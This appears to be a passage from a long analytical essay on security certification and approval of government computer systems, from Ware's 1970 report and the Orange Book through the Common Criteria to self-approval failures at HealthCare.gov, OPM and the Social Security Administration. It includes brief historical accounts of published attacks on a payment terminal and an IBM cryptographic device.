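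After testing, the certifier could certify the system, recommend approval with a deadline for repairs, or recommend against approval if even the short-term risk was unacceptable. The commander then decided, so the certifier could not stop the system either. If the system failed to meet the agreed requirements but the mission urgently needed it, the commander could issue a temporary approval, and the four would return to negotiating how to fix the problems. They could agree to shorten the schedule, or to reuse earlier solutions and test less, but not to drop a security requirement.

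A commander may still be a better approver than the head of a civilian benefits programme, because the commander bears a large share of the loss as well as the benefit. If an enemy reads the commander's plans, the commander's own troops may die. But the commander bears less of the harm to other units that share a network with the system. The Pentagon wanted a standard process partly because uneven security in one system could endanger the infrastructure that others relied on.

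### How much of Ware's separation survived

The Pentagon kept the distinction between testing a system and running it, but made optional most of the independence that Ware's task force wanted for the testers. The task force had insisted on penetration testing by outsiders who answered to neither the designers nor the operators. Under DITSCAP, the Pentagon only "strongly recommended" penetration testing, and only for certain classes of system. The certifier also lost the power to limit the data a system could hold and became an adviser to the approver.

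By the 1990s, however, the approver was more clearly separate from the programme manager, and the US military still keeps the two roles apart. This protects against a manager who wants to deliver on time, but not against a commander who wants to use the system. Ware's strongest rules protected against both, because they excluded the operating agency as well as the designers.

There were practical reasons for retreating from the 1970 plan. Ware's group had in mind a few large, expensive machines, each of which might justify a special team. The 1988 directive also applied to personal computers and word processors, and no outside agency could have examined them all. Experts were also scarce. The National Computer Security Center noted in 1994 that most organisations lacked the staff to do much of the certification work themselves and might have to borrow specialists.

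These reasons justify using fewer outside teams, but they do not explain why the Pentagon let approvers of its most important systems decide whether to ask the NSA for help. The Pentagon could have required outside tests for a short list of critical systems and left the rest to their owners. The Army's scale shows that officials could sort systems by sensitivity, though for most classified data they used it to choose a more senior approver from the same service.

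Outside examination survived best for commercial products, because thousands of offices might buy the same operating system and the NSA could test its design once and publish the result for all of them.

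## The NSA as outside evaluator, and the commercial laboratories that followed

In 1981 the Pentagon opened a centre inside the NSA, later called the National Computer Security Center, to evaluate the security of commercial computer products. Its evaluators answered to neither the vendor nor the office that would use the product, and vendors paid nothing for an evaluation. But the centre did not approve systems. If an Army command bought the most highly rated operating system on the market, the command's own approving authority still decided whether to run it and accept the risk.

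Around the end of the 1990s, commercial laboratories took over this testing. A vendor that wants a certificate now chooses and pays the laboratory.

### Grades from D to A1

In the 1970s the Pentagon paid contractors to build custom secure operating systems. Schaefer, who became the centre's chief scientist in 1982, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that such systems became expensive and fragile as manufacturers dropped the hardware and developers moved on. The centre planned instead to publish criteria, let manufacturers build ordinary products that met them, and put the results on an Evaluated Products List for government buyers.

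The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, came out in August 1983 and became a Pentagon standard in December 1985.

The Orange Book's main dividing line is between discretionary and mandatory controls. Under discretionary controls, the owner of a file decides who may read it. This protects poorly against a program with a hidden purpose, because a program run by a colonel has the colonel's permissions and can copy secret files to a place where others can read them. Under mandatory controls, the computer labels every file and user and stops programs from copying Top Secret data into a file with a lower label, even if the colonel would allow it.

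Each class included the requirements of the classes below it:

| Class | What the product needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; this class was for products that failed to reach a higher one |
| C1 | Discretionary controls, and protection of the operating system from its users |
| C2 | A log of security events that could be traced to individual users |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory controls |
| B2 | Mandatory controls on everything a user's program could reach, and limits on hidden signals between programs |
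| B3 | Security code kept apart from the rest and simple enough to analyse fully |
| A1 | A mathematical proof that the design matched the security rules |

A program can send a hidden signal, for example, by filling and emptying the disc in a pattern that another program can read. The proof for A1 covered the design but not the finished code. An early draft had a class A2 that extended the proof to the code, but the centre dropped it because nobody could yet do such a proof.

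Some specialists wanted developers to pick each product's requirements from a menu. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, argued for a single scale because procurement officers don't know how to compare security designs. Schell won, and a companion guide helped buyers work out which class their setting needed.

The centre soon showed that it was willing to disappoint a large vendor. Its first draft had used IBM's RACF, which controls access to files on mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 RACF received only a C1. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that RACF did not stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones, a danger that Ware's group had described in 1970. Schaefer remembers a different reason, that IBM let customers switch off the log to make the machine faster. He adds that the result embarrassed him and the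 centre's director more than it embarrassed the IBM executive who collected the certificate.

### How evaluations became slow

Teams of government staff and contractors examined each product's design, features, tests and manuals. The Orange Book required four kinds of document at classes C2 and B1: a user guide, an administrator manual, test records and a fairly brief account of the design. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents even for these classes, because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. The request was reasonable, but many vendors had no such documents and had to pay people to write them. According to Lipner, the documents satisfied the evaluators but did nothing to guide the engineers.

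The wording of the criteria caused more delay. C2 required controls on "named objects", which clearly included files, but it was unclear whether they also included the channels through which two programs exchange messages. When evaluators asked the people who had written the criteria what a phrase meant, they often disagreed with each other. The centre began to settle such questions through formal interpretations, which evaluators then treated like case law. Schaefer says that one interpretation could take weeks, months or years. Meanwhile the vendor had to guess, and changing the design later could be very expensive.

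Interpretations also tended to add requirements, a tendency people at the centre called "criteria creep". In 1988, someone on the centre's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner quotes this definition to illustrate the evaluators' outlook, and it helps explain why vendors found the process one-sided.

By the time the centre had rated a product, the vendor was often selling a version several releases newer. Some vendors gave up during an evaluation because their hardware had become obsolete. The centre eventually let vendors of products in the lower classes keep a rating through small updates without a full re-evaluation. Schaefer twice pressed senior managers to break a deadlock, once over an A1 product and once over a B2.

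Like the separate approver in the earlier invented example, the evaluators bore none of the vendor's losses from delay. But their incentives were probably only part of the problem. The criteria were ambiguous, few people in the country had experience of building secure operating systems, and most of those preferred building them to checking them. The centre and its contractors hired young graduates, and vendors complained that these graduates knew less than the engineers whose work they judged.

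### Why so few products earned a rating

Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 20 came in the first seven years. Sixty of the 76 were at C2 or B1, and 15 were at B2 or above, the classes the centre had cared about most.

Schaefer thinks the slow and overcautious process drove vendors away, because they could not predict what a rating would cost or when they would get it. Lipner blames the shortage of highly rated products mostly on weak demand. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting firm.

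Buyers were unenthusiastic. People found mandatory controls confusing, and a secure message system produced in a Navy experiment was almost unusable. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use the controls. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's own director or most of its office chiefs to use products from the list.

Military purchasing made things worse in contradictory ways. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because Honeywell's Multics was the only product with that rating, which would have made the requirement anticompetitive. Other offices asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, a rating that did not exist.

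Later events support Lipner's explanation. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, a policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors began to submit their standard products, and the centre completed 17 evaluations in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Even a slow evaluator could evidently complete more evaluations when vendors had a reason to wait. Slowness probably did more damage at B2 and above, where the work was hardest and vendors could expect few sales.

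The ratings' effect on security is harder to judge. The evaluators found and corrected technical problems in Multics and in Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 product. Most large vendors also added the controls needed for C2, though Lipner is unsure whether they would have done so anyway. At a 2004 National Academies workshop, one panelist said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

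### The dispute over civilian computers

Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official behind the plan to evaluate commercial products, considered putting the centre in the National Bureau of Standards instead of the NSA. The Bureau, which later became NIST, was a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. When Walker raised the idea in 1980 with Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, Inman said he would go to the President to stop it.

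Four years later President Reagan extended the NSA's role to civilian computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), also known as National Security Decision Directive 145 or NSDD-145, covered classified information and any "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It made the NSA's director the National Manager for the security of these systems, with authority to:

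- review and approve all security standards, techniques, systems and equipment
- examine government systems and judge how vulnerable they were to hostile interception
- run a technical centre to evaluate and certify the security of systems.

The National Bureau of Standards would still issue computer security standards for federal agencies, but only those approved by a steering group under the President's national security adviser.

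The NSA still had no formal power to decide whether a civilian system could run. Agency heads remained responsible for the security of their own systems, and the NSA needed a department head's approval to examine that department's facilities. But an agency head would have found it hard to defend a system that the National Manager had called insecure, and the NSA would have had great influence over what counted as secure.

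One objection was that the NSA had a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so if it found a flaw in a product sold around the world, it might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Its defenders could reply that the American military used the same products and would suffer from the same flaw. That reply is good for an operating system the Pentagon uses, but weaker for specialised software that only a benefits agency runs.

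People also worried about a spy agency looking into computers that held citizens' records, especially so soon after Watergate. The directive offered some protection by requiring the NSA to obey the law and to tell an agency's head before monitoring its systems. But people outside government could not easily check whether the NSA complied.

The NSA's priorities were also a problem, because its experts thought mainly about enemies stealing secrets, and the Orange Book reflects this. The people who run a benefits system also need to keep secrets, but they may worry more about a wrong payment or a week without any payments. An evaluator with military priorities could make them pay for protection they do not need and could give too little attention to the failures they fear. But the user accounts and logs required for C2 are useful in nearly any office.

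The best argument for the NSA was that it had the experts. Building a second group in a civilian agency would take years and compete for the same few people, and attackers could target computers in any department. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, called the directive a positive step towards a policy for protecting sensitive information in its congressional testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985).

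Opposition grew after the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended protection to information whose loss could harm government interests other than national security. That could cover almost any federal record. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards and guidelines for unclassified federal computer systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. The act did not cover classified systems or some sensitive military ones, and in 1990 a new White House directive kept the role of National Manager but limited it to national security systems.

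The act decided who would write civilian standards but did not create a civilian approver. Agencies kept approving their own systems, now under standards from a body that had no spying mission but also lacked the authority to block those approvals.

### Laboratories that the vendor chooses

The centre evaluated only American vendors' products. Other countries set up their own schemes, and many adopted shared criteria called ITSEC. An American company that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic might need two evaluations. Talks in the 1990s led to the Common Criteria, a single international standard that replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. Participating countries accept one another's certificates.

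The Common Criteria are closer to the menu Schell had opposed. A document called a protection profile lists the security requirements for one kind of product, such as a firewall or a payment terminal, and the laboratory tests the product against it. This approach suits products that hold no military secrets, but Schaefer thinks buyers struggle to compare so many slightly different profiles.

The vendor chooses a commercial laboratory and pays for the evaluation, much as cloud companies pay the assessors who test their services for the US government. The laboratory sends its report to a government body, which decides whether to issue the certificate. The government also licenses the laboratories and can withdraw a licence for poor work.

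In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) call it a clear conflict of interest for vendors to choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, because a vendor will want a laboratory that asks few questions or finishes quickly. They knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and stricter laboratories told them they had lost business because of their standards. This fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose and pay them. The government's review of each report should help, but reviewers who see only the report may not notice a test that the laboratory left out.

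There is much stronger evidence that the NSA's centre was slow than that the commercial laboratories that replaced it were quick. Commercial laboratories are often assumed to be faster because they can hire more staff when demand rises and may lose customers if they are slow. But neither Lipner nor Murdoch and colleagues compare how long the two kinds of evaluation took. Lipner says that early Common Criteria evaluations were much like the old ones, with extensive design documents and frequent interpretations, and Murdoch and colleagues found certification under the new system expensive and slow.

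### The payment terminal and the paperclip

Customers paying by card in a shop type a PIN into a terminal. A thief who records the PIN and the card's details can copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in cash machines that still read stripes. The Common Criteria profile for terminals therefore required them to resist or detect any device added to capture PINs.

Murdoch and colleagues examined the Ingenico i3300, a terminal advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in its case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device. Criminals were using similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

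The researchers could not find out which laboratory had tested the terminal, and nobody would give them the certification report. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it but that no government certification body had been involved. The scheme belonged to APACS, the trade body for British payment firms, which described such terminals as "evaluated" rather than "certified", but vendors called them certified. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in the United Kingdom, seemed uninterested in stopping them.

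The case is evidence of what can happen when a vendor pays for a test and nobody outside the industry reviews it. It is not a fair test of the Common Criteria as designed, because the government's check was missing.

Customers often paid for these failures. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank might accuse them of being careless with their PIN, or even of lying. Banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that their systems were secure, but often refused to disclose the reports. Without a report, a customer's expert could not show what the laboratory had failed to test.

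Murdoch and colleagues attribute several weaknesses in modern certification to a failure to follow the advice in Ware's 1970 report. Ware's task force wanted the inspectors to act for the authority responsible for the system. But in the payments industry, the vendor hires the inspectors, and responsibility is spread among banks, card companies, vendors and customers.

The task force also warned against combining certified and uncertified parts. IBM's 4758, a device that banks used to guard their encryption keys, shows why. It had the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for encryption equipment that also relies on vendor-paid laboratories. Testers had examined its defences against drilling, X-rays and extreme temperatures, but not the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys.

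That software protected important keys by letting them leave the device only in encrypted form, under another long key. A long key had two halves, each the length of an older, weaker kind of key. In 2001 a researcher found a way round this:

1. The attacker asks the device for two short keys and finds their values by trying every possibility, which took about two days at the time.
2. The attacker joins them to make one long key. The software allows this because it does not check that the two halves belong together.
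3. The attacker asks the device to export the bank's keys, encrypted under the new long key, and then decrypts them.

All the physical defences were still working. A laboratory with no financial ties to IBM would also have missed the flaw if it had been asked to test only the hardware and core software. But payment can affect what gets tested, because a vendor that pays for an evaluation has a reason to submit the parts most likely to pass.

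The 1970 report also called for checks on each installation and for new tests when circumstances changed. A Common Criteria certificate covers a product's design, so it cannot show whether a shop has installed the terminal safely. Visa and MasterCard do some such checks but keep the results private. Certificates for terminals did expire, but usually after the vendor had stopped selling the product. Murdoch and colleagues suggest retesting terminals whenever criminals develop a better attack.

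They accept that there were good economic reasons to use commercial laboratories. But they suggest that when other people have to rely on a certificate, the manufacturer should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory and the level of testing. A bank or regulator could choose instead, and the manufacturer would still pay.

### Narrower tests since 2014

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products seemed to do no better under attack than others. The comparison is rough because popular products attract both more evaluations and more attackers. Even so, by 2005 some of the national bodies running the Common Criteria were questioning their methods, and they eventually decided that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit.

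In early 2014 the American body that succeeded the NSA's centre announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and replaced them with narrow tests of specified features. Laboratories can repeat these tests consistently, which leaves less room for long arguments or generous judgements. But a product can pass every test and still have a serious flaw elsewhere, as the IBM device did.

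The Common Criteria remain in wide use. Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out evaluations and nine more that accepted the results. The European Union based its own certification scheme on them, which has applied since February 2025. Private bodies can issue certificates at the scheme's lower level, but at the higher level a national authority must issue the certificate, approve it or delegate the task.

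## Agencies that approved their own systems: HealthCare.gov, the personnel office and Social Security

Civilian agencies decided for themselves whether to open their own systems, since neither the NSA's ratings nor the commercial laboratories' certificates settled the question. At three agencies, officials put a system into service, or kept old ones running, after warnings about the risk. Thieves stole records on 21.5 million people from one agency. Another agency's system apparently came through its first months unharmed, and the facts of the third case are still disputed.

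All three cases became public because something went wrong or somebody complained. They can show how self-approval fails but not how often it fails, because Congress rarely holds hearings on systems that agencies approved sensibly.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the federal website where people buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) ran the project and had promised to open the site on 1 October 2013. The site used a data hub that handled applicants' incomes, immigration status and Social Security numbers.

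Contractors ran out of time to finish testing the site. According to InformationWeek's *HealthCare.gov Faced Security Risks, Feds Were Told*, they could not test it from end to end until the insurance policies were in the system in mid-September. On 27 September, four days before the launch, Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS, received an internal memo stating that the contractors had not tested all the safeguards, which left "a level of uncertainty that can be deemed as a high risk". Vote Smart (2014) reproduces a letter that quotes a risk memo accompanying the authorization. In that memo, officials attributed the unfinished assessment to "systems readiness issues", meaning that the site was not ready for the testers.

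Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, told congressional investigators that she had already recommended refusing the authorization on 20 September. She said she told the top IT officials at both CMS and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services. She cited incomplete testing and unknown risks, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Fact Sheet* (2014). The committee's majority opposed the health care law and chose which extracts from her interview to publish, but Fryer gave the same account at an open hearing, which CBS News' *Security chief* covered.

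Tavenner signed an interim authorization on 27 September. Presumably she signed it herself because her security chief had advised refusing it, and a more junior official would have found it hard to accept a high risk for the whole agency. She could find money and staff for repairs, but she also led the agency that had promised the launch date, so she was poorly placed to judge the risk neutrally.

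The memo to Tavenner recommended a dedicated security team, daily tests and a full security test within two to three months. Such conditions are a reasonable way to handle a deadline. The letter that Vote Smart reproduces also objects that the Office of Management and Budget did not recognise interim authorizations.

Fryer objected mainly to the lack of evidence. An official can accept a known weakness, such as the unread logs in the invented benefits database, because testers have described it and someone can estimate the harm. Tavenner accepted weaknesses without knowing how many there were or how serious they were. The daily tests could reveal them sooner, but could not protect people who applied before the testers found a problem.

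Fryer was also unhappy about the security approvals for the states' own systems. 397 News quoted an email she wrote on 29 September, two days before the launch: "The front office is signing them whether or not they are a high risk." If she was right, approval had become a formality, since a system's risk did not affect whether it was approved.

Fryer's warning may not have reached Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, who said that nobody had advised her to delay the launch, InformationWeek reported. Fryer had told senior IT officials in Sebelius's department that the site should not have its authorization. Both accounts can be true, because officials can soften advice against signing a security document as they pass it on. An approver's refusal would have been harder to overlook, since the site could not have opened without a signature.

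Many people could not get through an application in October because of software and capacity failures, which do not show that the security decision was wrong. The early security results were good. Testers completed the full assessment on 18 December, 82 days after Tavenner signed and within the recommended period. At a hearing in January, Fryer said that there had been no successful attacks since the launch and that nobody had maliciously obtained personal information, according to ABC News' *Passes Critical Security Tests* (2014). She now recommended a new authorization when the first one expired in March.

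Her testimony is somewhat credible because she had opposed the launch and had no need to defend it. But it covers only the first three and a half months, and CMS may have missed some attacks. Testers found several serious weaknesses in November and December. CMS fixed them, but some had presumably existed while people were entering their Social Security numbers.

According to a U.S. House hearing record, four outside experts told a committee in November that the site was not secure and should not have opened. One of them, David Kennedy, saw "clear indicators that even basic security was not built into" the site, and seven other researchers signed a letter supporting his later analysis. Federal auditors were still asking for improvements the following September. That month, the House Oversight Committee reprinted their report on weaknesses in the site's security and privacy controls in *Examining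 Obamacare's Failures in Security, Accountability, and Transparency* (2014).

The lack of an early breach doesn't show that Tavenner was right to go ahead, because a bad decision can still turn out well. She had some good reasons, since people were waiting for insurance and she had a plan for the missing tests. A separate approver might well have made the same decision. But if that approver had withheld approval until the December assessment, the delay would have done less harm than CMS probably feared, because the site was of so little use in its first weeks.

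### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, holds files on government employees and applicants for government jobs. In 2014, OPM was still running systems whose approvals had lapsed.

The warning came from OPM's inspector general, whose office had been criticising the agency's authorizations for years. Inspectors general are auditors based inside federal agencies who report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, and they are meant to be independent of the managers they audit. Under FISMA, they evaluate their agencies' information security every year.

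In testimony to Congress, Esser (2015), the assistant inspector general for audits, said that a 2010 audit had found OPM's approval packages incomplete, inconsistent and of poor quality. OPM improved, and by 2012 the auditors had dropped the complaint. But the problem returned in fiscal year 2014, when 21 systems were due for a new assessment and authorization and OPM failed to complete 11 of them on time. Those 11 systems kept running without a valid authorization, although the Office of Management and Budget required one for every federal system.

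The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* classed this as a "material weakness", an auditor's term for a serious failure of internal control. It also found that OPM did not routinely scan all its operating platforms for security problems. Some systems therefore lacked both the periodic assessment and routine scans that might have caught the same flaws.

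The auditors advised OPM's director to consider shutting down the 11 systems that lacked authorization. The director refused and kept them running, according to The Washington Times (2015), which put the total number of OPM systems at 47, so the 11 were nearly a quarter of them. Closing all 11 at once would have interrupted much of the agency's work, and an expired approval did not prove that a system was unsafe. Refusing on those grounds would have been reasonable if OPM had then tested the most sensitive systems quickly.

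Instead, OPM put off the tests. In April 2015 its chief information officer, Donna Seymour, extended the expired authorizations, Nextgov's *IG* (2015) reported. OPM was modernising its equipment, and officials argued that every system would need a new authorization afterwards anyway. The inspector general's office warned of the "extreme risk" of neglecting security in the meantime, according to Federal News Network. OPM's argument would have been better if the modernisation had been nearly finished, but the agency soon scrapped it. FedScoop's *Audit* reported that the systems stayed in their old environment without valid authorizations.

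By then OPM had disclosed a theft of personal information on 21.5 million current, former and prospective federal employees, the figure given in CU Times' *OPM Struggles With Security Compliance* (2015). It is not established that the attackers got in through the systems whose approvals had lapsed. It is plausible that some of the stolen data was on those systems, because the Washington Times reported an auditor's concern about out-of-date background-check systems, and OPM would hold data on prospective employees largely because it checks their backgrounds. Even if so, the attackers might have used a weakness that a new assessment would have missed.

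In a 2017 report, the auditors acknowledged that a system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure, but said it was at "significantly higher risk" of containing unidentified weaknesses. Lapsed approvals are best understood as a sign that OPM knew too little about its own systems, much as CMS had about HealthCare.gov.

OPM was slow to change its practices after the theft. The next yearly audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*, found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization, about twice as many as before. The auditors also found that OPM had no comprehensive inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. Without one, an agency can't tell exactly which machines an authorization covers, so even a valid authorization may leave some out.

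OPM agreed that all its active systems should have authorizations, and in the 2016 fiscal year it began what it called an "authorization sprint". Federal News Network reported that the agency had issued 15 authorizations, was working on seven more and hoped to finish by the end of the year. The auditors again recommended that OPM consider shutting systems down. They also wanted it to include FISMA compliance in its performance metrics, which might have given managers a personal reason to care about lapsed approvals.

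The sprint produced approvals faster than good tests. OPM's main network received a one-year provisional authorization in September 2016, but its security plan lacked information about hardware, software and some of its safeguards. Auditors also thought that flaws in the testing had "likely prevented" the testers from finding vulnerabilities, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017). OPM's new chief information officer, Dave DeVries, replied that the auditors had not seen all the documents. If the auditors were right, the network had a current authorization even though OPM did not know how secure it was. Counting expired authorizations helps find neglected systems, but an agency can reduce the count without making anything more secure.

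### The Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits and issues the numbers that identify Americans to employers, banks and tax officials. Its Numident database holds the information people supply when they apply for a number, including their date and place of birth, citizenship, race and parents' names. A thief could use these details to impersonate someone for decades, because nobody can change their place of birth after a leak.

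In August 2025, SSA's chief data officer, Charles Borges, complained to Congress that officials linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had put a live copy of Numident into a cloud environment without independent security controls. President Trump had created DOGE in January to cut costs and modernise government technology. Most of the detail comes from the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), written by his lawyers. Borges relied partly on what colleagues told him, but the disclosure also cites emails, a risk assessment and the signed authorization.

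The disclosure gives this sequence of events in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June | The Supreme Court suspends a lower court's order that had restricted DOGE staff's access to personal data |
| 10–11 June | An employee asks for a cloud environment that could hold a copy of Numident, and the request grows to include full administrative control |
| 12 June | A career official sends the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, a formal risk assessment |
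| 16 June | Career staff separate the question of who controls the environment from the question of whether real data may go into it |
| 23–24 June | Officials grant the control but withhold approval for the data until they understand how to monitor it |
| 25 June | Officials refer the data transfer to Michael Russo, a former chief information officer, who approves it |
| 15 July | Moghaddassi signs a provisional authorization to operate |

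Career staff in the chief information officer's own office assessed the risk as very high and named four problems. The environment had no authorization to operate. Its developers planned to import Numident and would be able to import other live data too, and unauthorized access to Numident would be "catastrophic". The developers could also make parts of the environment public without the infrastructure staff who normally controlled this. And they could switch on cloud services that the government had not approved.

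The staff recommended that the developers use something other than live data, work with the infrastructure division and obtain a proper authorization, but they did not oppose the project outright. Borges thought the stated purpose, improving how SSA exchanges data, was not inherently dangerous with the right safeguards. As far as he knew, the agency never followed any of the three recommendations.

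According to reports that Borges received, the information security office decided after 24 June that live Numident data could not go into a test environment. If so, someone at SSA refused, but the refusal was not upheld. Russo approved the transfer on 25 June, by which time he had moved from chief information officer to an advisory role. It looks as if the decision went to someone more willing to approve, although the order of the two decisions is uncertain.

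Moghaddassi gave his authorization three weeks later, writing that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and that he accepted all the risks. Formally, he did what American rules require of an authorizing official, and agency policy required the chief information officer's signature for a risk this high. But he had little independence from the people asking. He had worked for two of Elon Musk's companies and as a DOGE engineer at SSA before becoming chief information officer in June. An employee in his office also told Borges that Moghaddassi owned the two cloud accounts involved. An account owner is not necessarily the system owner in NIST's sense, but if he was both, he broke the rule that the system owner and the approver must be different people.

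Borges's lawyers objected that the public would carry the risk that Moghaddassi said he was accepting. In the worst case, they said, the government might have to issue a new Social Security number to everyone who had one.

SSA rejected the complaint. It told NPR (2025) that the copy had stayed inside its secure environment, where senior career officials had administrative access with oversight from the security team. Bisignano (2025), the head of SSA, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the acting chief information security officer had reviewed the allegation and found it "unfounded". According to the letter, the data was on a secured server that had historically held it and that the agency monitored continuously. The letter also said that nobody had accessed or shared the data without authorization and that officials had followed the normal process.

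These descriptions conflict. An employee in the chief information officer's office had told Borges on 11 August that users, not the infrastructure division, administered the accounts. Bisignano wrote that SSA had never transferred Numident to a "private cloud" and did not have one. The risk assessment had described a "virtual private cloud", a walled-off section of a larger commercial cloud service, so the two sides may partly be arguing about terms. But Bisignano did not explain the 15 July authorization in his letter, and it would be odd for an official to accept all the risks of an arrangement that followed normal practice.

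SSA's review was not independent either. The agency had its acting security chief, chief legal counsel and chief information officers examine the allegation, although a chief information officer had made the decision Borges was complaining about. Borges also said the general counsel's office had advised employees not to answer his questions. The review may still have reached the right conclusion, but outsiders have had to trust the agency on that.

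That became harder in January 2026, when government lawyers corrected several statements SSA had made in *AFSCME v. SSA*, a lawsuit over DOGE's access. Swift (2026) sent the corrections to the appeals court on behalf of the unions and retirees who had sued. For about ten days in March 2025, DOGE staff at SSA had shared data through an outside company's server, Cloudflare, which SSA had not approved for its data. SSA had not known about this and could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the server. One team member had also emailed an encrypted file and copied in a senior DOGE adviser outside the agency. SSA believed the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people but could not open it to check.

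These events are relevant to SSA's promise that it monitored its systems continuously, because the agency took months to discover what its own staff had done. The government still maintained that its earlier statements about SSA's safeguards were accurate. The events happened before the cloud copy and do not prove anything about it.

In March 2026, SSA's inspector general began looking into a separate anonymous complaint. According to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026), a former DOGE engineer had allegedly told colleagues he kept copies of Numident and of a database of deaths, at least one of them on a thumb drive. SSA said it, the engineer and his new employer had all refuted the claim. Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2026) noted that the Washington Post, which first reported the complaint, had not independently confirmed it. The inspector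 general passed the complaint to federal auditors who were already examining DOGE's access at SSA.

Government lawyers argued in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the lawsuit was moot because SSA no longer had a DOGE team. In July, Democratic senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026) complained that SSA had again failed to answer their questions about a promised audit. The watchdog group American Oversight has also sued SSA for records, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*. By early October 2026, neither the inspector general nor Congress's auditors appeared to have published any finding on the cloud copy, and nobody had shown publicly that an outsider had obtained it.

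### Warning and refusing

OPM's inspector general was independent in several ways that matter for an approver. The auditors did not need the systems to keep running, and they published conclusions that embarrassed the agency. But they could only recommend a shutdown, and the director could decline. An approver with the same independence could have withdrawn the authorizations, leaving the director to fix the systems, persuade the approver or openly break the rules.

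The two roles also differ in how they get information. Someone who wants an approver's signature has a reason to hand over documents, because the system stays closed without it. An inspector has to ask for them, and the agency can stall. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), met this problem in an 18-month review of DOGE's access at six other agencies. *DOGE Data Protection* (2026), published on 29 September, reported that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs had not told GAO which systems DOGE staff could enter. Four other agencies gave answers too incomplete to establish how much access the staff had.

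GAO has a legal right to this kind of information, but its auditors had little success when they asserted it. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026), one agency's general counsel disputed the auditors' authority to do the work for the members of Congress who had requested it, and other agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. Even a successful inspection may not lead to changes for months. In April 2026 the auditors found incomplete safeguards on payment systems at a Treasury bureau and made six recommendations, none of which the bureau had carried out by September.

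Warnings still do some good. Fryer's advice may have encouraged CMS to adopt daily tests, and without the yearly audits the public would know much less about OPM. An inspector can also criticise a whole agency without having to decide what happens to any one system. If OPM's auditors had been able to close systems, they would have had to weigh the harm from closing them, and might have become more reluctant to report problems that would force them to act. They would also have been auditing their own approvals the following year.

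An approver's power to refuse is strongest before a system launches. HealthCare.gov needed a signature to launch, so withholding it would have kept the site closed. OPM's systems were already running, so someone would have had to order a shutdown and take the blame for the disruption. For running systems, an approver needs either the authority to disconnect them or a rule that shuts them down automatically when an approval expires. An automatic rule would be risky if a late form could stop people's pensions. The rule would make more sense with a short grace period and a named official who has to justify each extension.

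Refusals also need enforcement. In March 2025 a federal judge restricted DOGE's access to personal data at SSA. For about eleven weeks, she was an outsider with the power to stop the agency. The corrections that Swift sent to the appeals court describe two lapses. SSA gave one team member access to ten sets of personal data on 26 March and withdrew it a week later; the employee never used it. Another team member had access to call-centre records from April until June, and SSA could not say whether that person had looked at personal information. The judge depended on the agency to carry out her order and report any lapses, and government lawyers did not tell her about these two until January 2026.

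At Veterans Affairs, the security officials who were reportedly pressured to sign for unfinished systems had the power to approve them, which Fryer lacked. The commentator at Infosecurity Magazine thought that giving security officials this power was the real mistake. Like the Office of Management and Budget, he wanted the manager responsible for the work to sign, with the security officer running an independent assessment. He also thought that agencies had become fixated on the document itself, which system owners treated as protection against criticism.

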